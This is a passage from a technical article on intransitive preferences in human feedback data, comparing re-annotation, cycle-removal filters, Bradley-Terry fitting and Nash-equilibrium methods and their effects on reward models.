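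A small budget corrects more errors if the project repeats only the questions that got surprising answers on clear pairs. Of 1,000 answers on pairs where p is 97%, about 30 will be wrong. Asking twice more about those 30 takes 60 judgments and corrects 28 of them. Asking twice more about 1,000 near-ties takes 2,000 judgments and corrects a net 25. The project needs a reward model or other people's answers to identify surprising answers. Unlike deleting a surprising answer, repeating the question lets an annotator with unusual tastes confirm their choice.

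Projects shouldn't extend this rule to near-ties. If a project asks again only when the annotator disagrees with the reward model, it gives extra chances to win to the favoured response alone. On pairs where p is 55%, that response's share would rise to 69% without any change in the annotator's preferences.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues direct new annotation in a similar way. They compare their reward model's predictions with human-checked answers, then find eight similar unlabelled pairs for each mistake, but only one for a correct prediction made with 90% confidence. AI judges label these pairs, using human-checked examples as a guide. This improves coverage where the reward model is weak, but doesn't show whether the original annotators would stand by their answers.

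### Removing answers to break cycles

If a cycle comes from a slip, removing the mistaken answer solves the problem. The usual approach is to remove as few answers as possible. The annotator in the section on counting cycles compared five responses and produced two cycles that shared one answer. Removing that answer leaves nine answers and a complete ranking.

A single cycle is harder to resolve. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, removing any one of the three answers breaks the cycle, but each removal puts a different response first. The data give no reason to prefer one ranking to the others.

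Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, used a different rule to clean training data for an AI judge. A large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compared pairs of responses from 14 language models, seeing each pair in both orders. Yu and colleagues counted a tie when the verdict changed with the order. They then looked for groups in which a chain of preferences or ties led from each response to every other. They ranked the responses in each group by number of wins and dropped every verdict that disagreed with this ranking.

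In a single cycle of three responses, each has one win, so this rule drops all three answers. This avoids an arbitrary ranking but can discard more answers than necessary. For the annotator with five responses, it would drop three answers instead of one, because two pairs of responses are tied on wins.

The rule removed about 20% of the training data. Yu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge on the rest and tested it on responses from seven other language models. Removing the conflicting verdicts made the judge more consistent. On average across five sets of questions, 47% of responses fell in non-transitive groups, compared with 60% when the judge had trained on all the data and 60% when the researchers had removed a random 20%.

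It barely improved accuracy. In tests of each trained judge on about 650 questions, average agreement with human preferences rose from 66.5% to 67.1%, a difference of about four questions. Some of the greater consistency may also have come from weaker position effects, because when the large model's verdict changed with the order, at most one of its two verdicts could agree with the final ranking, and the rule dropped any that didn't.

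### Fitting scores through cycles

Developers can also leave cycles in the data and fit a Bradley-Terry model anyway. A single cycle among three responses then gives them equal scores. This is sensible if the annotator was guessing, but wrong if they follow a rule and would give the same three answers every time.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe the Bradley-Terry model as a smooth approximation to preferences that are noisy and partly intransitive. They expect cycles mainly where responses differ in style but hardly in substance, where a task has several good answers, or where groups of annotators disagree. To limit conflicts, they trained one reward model only on human-verified pairs. They kept other pairs if the label agreed with this model and with either the best of their other reward models or AI judges.

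Filtering out every pair that disagrees with a reward model removes all cycles, because the response with the higher score wins in each remaining pair. This removes genuine cycles as well as accidental ones. If genuine cycles are as rare as most of the evidence on gambles suggests, the filter does little to distort any one person's preferences. It matters more for cycles that come from disagreements between groups, because it keeps the answers that match the reward model's scores.

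As evidence that their process improves consistency, Liu, Zeng and colleagues report how often different methods reproduced their human-verified labels. AI judges guided by human-checked examples matched 93% of labels on objective pairs and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people without AI tools. These figures measure agreement with one set of labels, not the number of cycles before or after the process.

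### Models that allow cycles

A preference model can compare two responses and predict which one a person would prefer, instead of scoring each separately. This lets it learn that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, in which case there is no best response to train toward. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues propose training the language model toward a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of responses that no alternative beats more than half the time.

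Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60%, and C to A 60%. With equal numbers of comparisons, a Bradley-Terry model ranks A first because A has the most wins, so training on the model's scores favours A even though people prefer C to A. The equilibrium is to produce C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth each, a mixture that wins half the time against any of the three. Against C, for example, it wins 40% of the time when it produces A, 60% when it produces B and 50% when it produces C, which averages 50% overall.

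The result depends heavily on whether small preferences are real. If the 60% for C over A comes from six choices out of ten, coin tosses would favour C at least that strongly 38% of the time. A model that allows cycles can fit this noise, while a Bradley-Terry model partly averages it out.

Allowing cycles also doesn't correct them. The annotator who traded accuracy against length preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. A had three factual errors and C had one, but the equilibrium would produce each response a third of the time. That may be a fair compromise between groups with different tastes, but a single annotator who saw the cycle might ask for C.

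Liu, Zeng and colleagues chose Bradley-Terry for simplicity and comparability, but note that developers could also train more flexible models on the filtered data. However, a filter that has already removed most cycles leaves such models little to learn about them.

### Effects on reward models

Filtering can make a large difference to a reward model. In an early version of the Skywork project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs didn't improve the starting model, but adding filtered pairs improved it steadily. In a separate test of one round, filtering by AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3.

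The quality of the human judgments mattered more than simply having a person make them. The reward model's score started at 71.0. It rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 when they also had written criteria for each pair, and by 3.2 when they also had search engines and AI assistants. Each method used a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on these sets had differed by up to 0.6 points beforehand, so the 0.4-point gain may not be a real improvement.

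Liu, Zeng and colleagues also reversed labels from the discarded pool and added those pairs back. The average score of their 8-billion-parameter model rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing random labels would only produce more random labels, so many of the discarded labels must have been systematically wrong, and dropping them wasted information. The researchers caution that they didn't check this pool rigorously and that it may contain noisy or unrepresentative preferences.

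These results don't show that filtering by self-agreement would help. Liu, Zeng and colleagues selected pairs by agreement with human-verified labels and with reward models, and about three quarters of their pairs had fairly objective answers. Yu and colleagues filtered out a model's contradictions and tested a judge, not a reward model. The 3-point gain that Kaufmann and colleagues found in *ResponseRank* came from agreement between annotators, who may or may not have been consistent with themselves.

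In a direct test, every annotator would first label some clear pairs more than once. Researchers would then train two reward models on equal numbers of pairs, one without the 20% of annotators who agreed with themselves least often on those repeated pairs, and the other without a random 20%. They would compare how well each model predicts new choices by all the annotators, including those left out of training. If the test used only consistent annotators, the first model could score higher just by learning that group's tastes.
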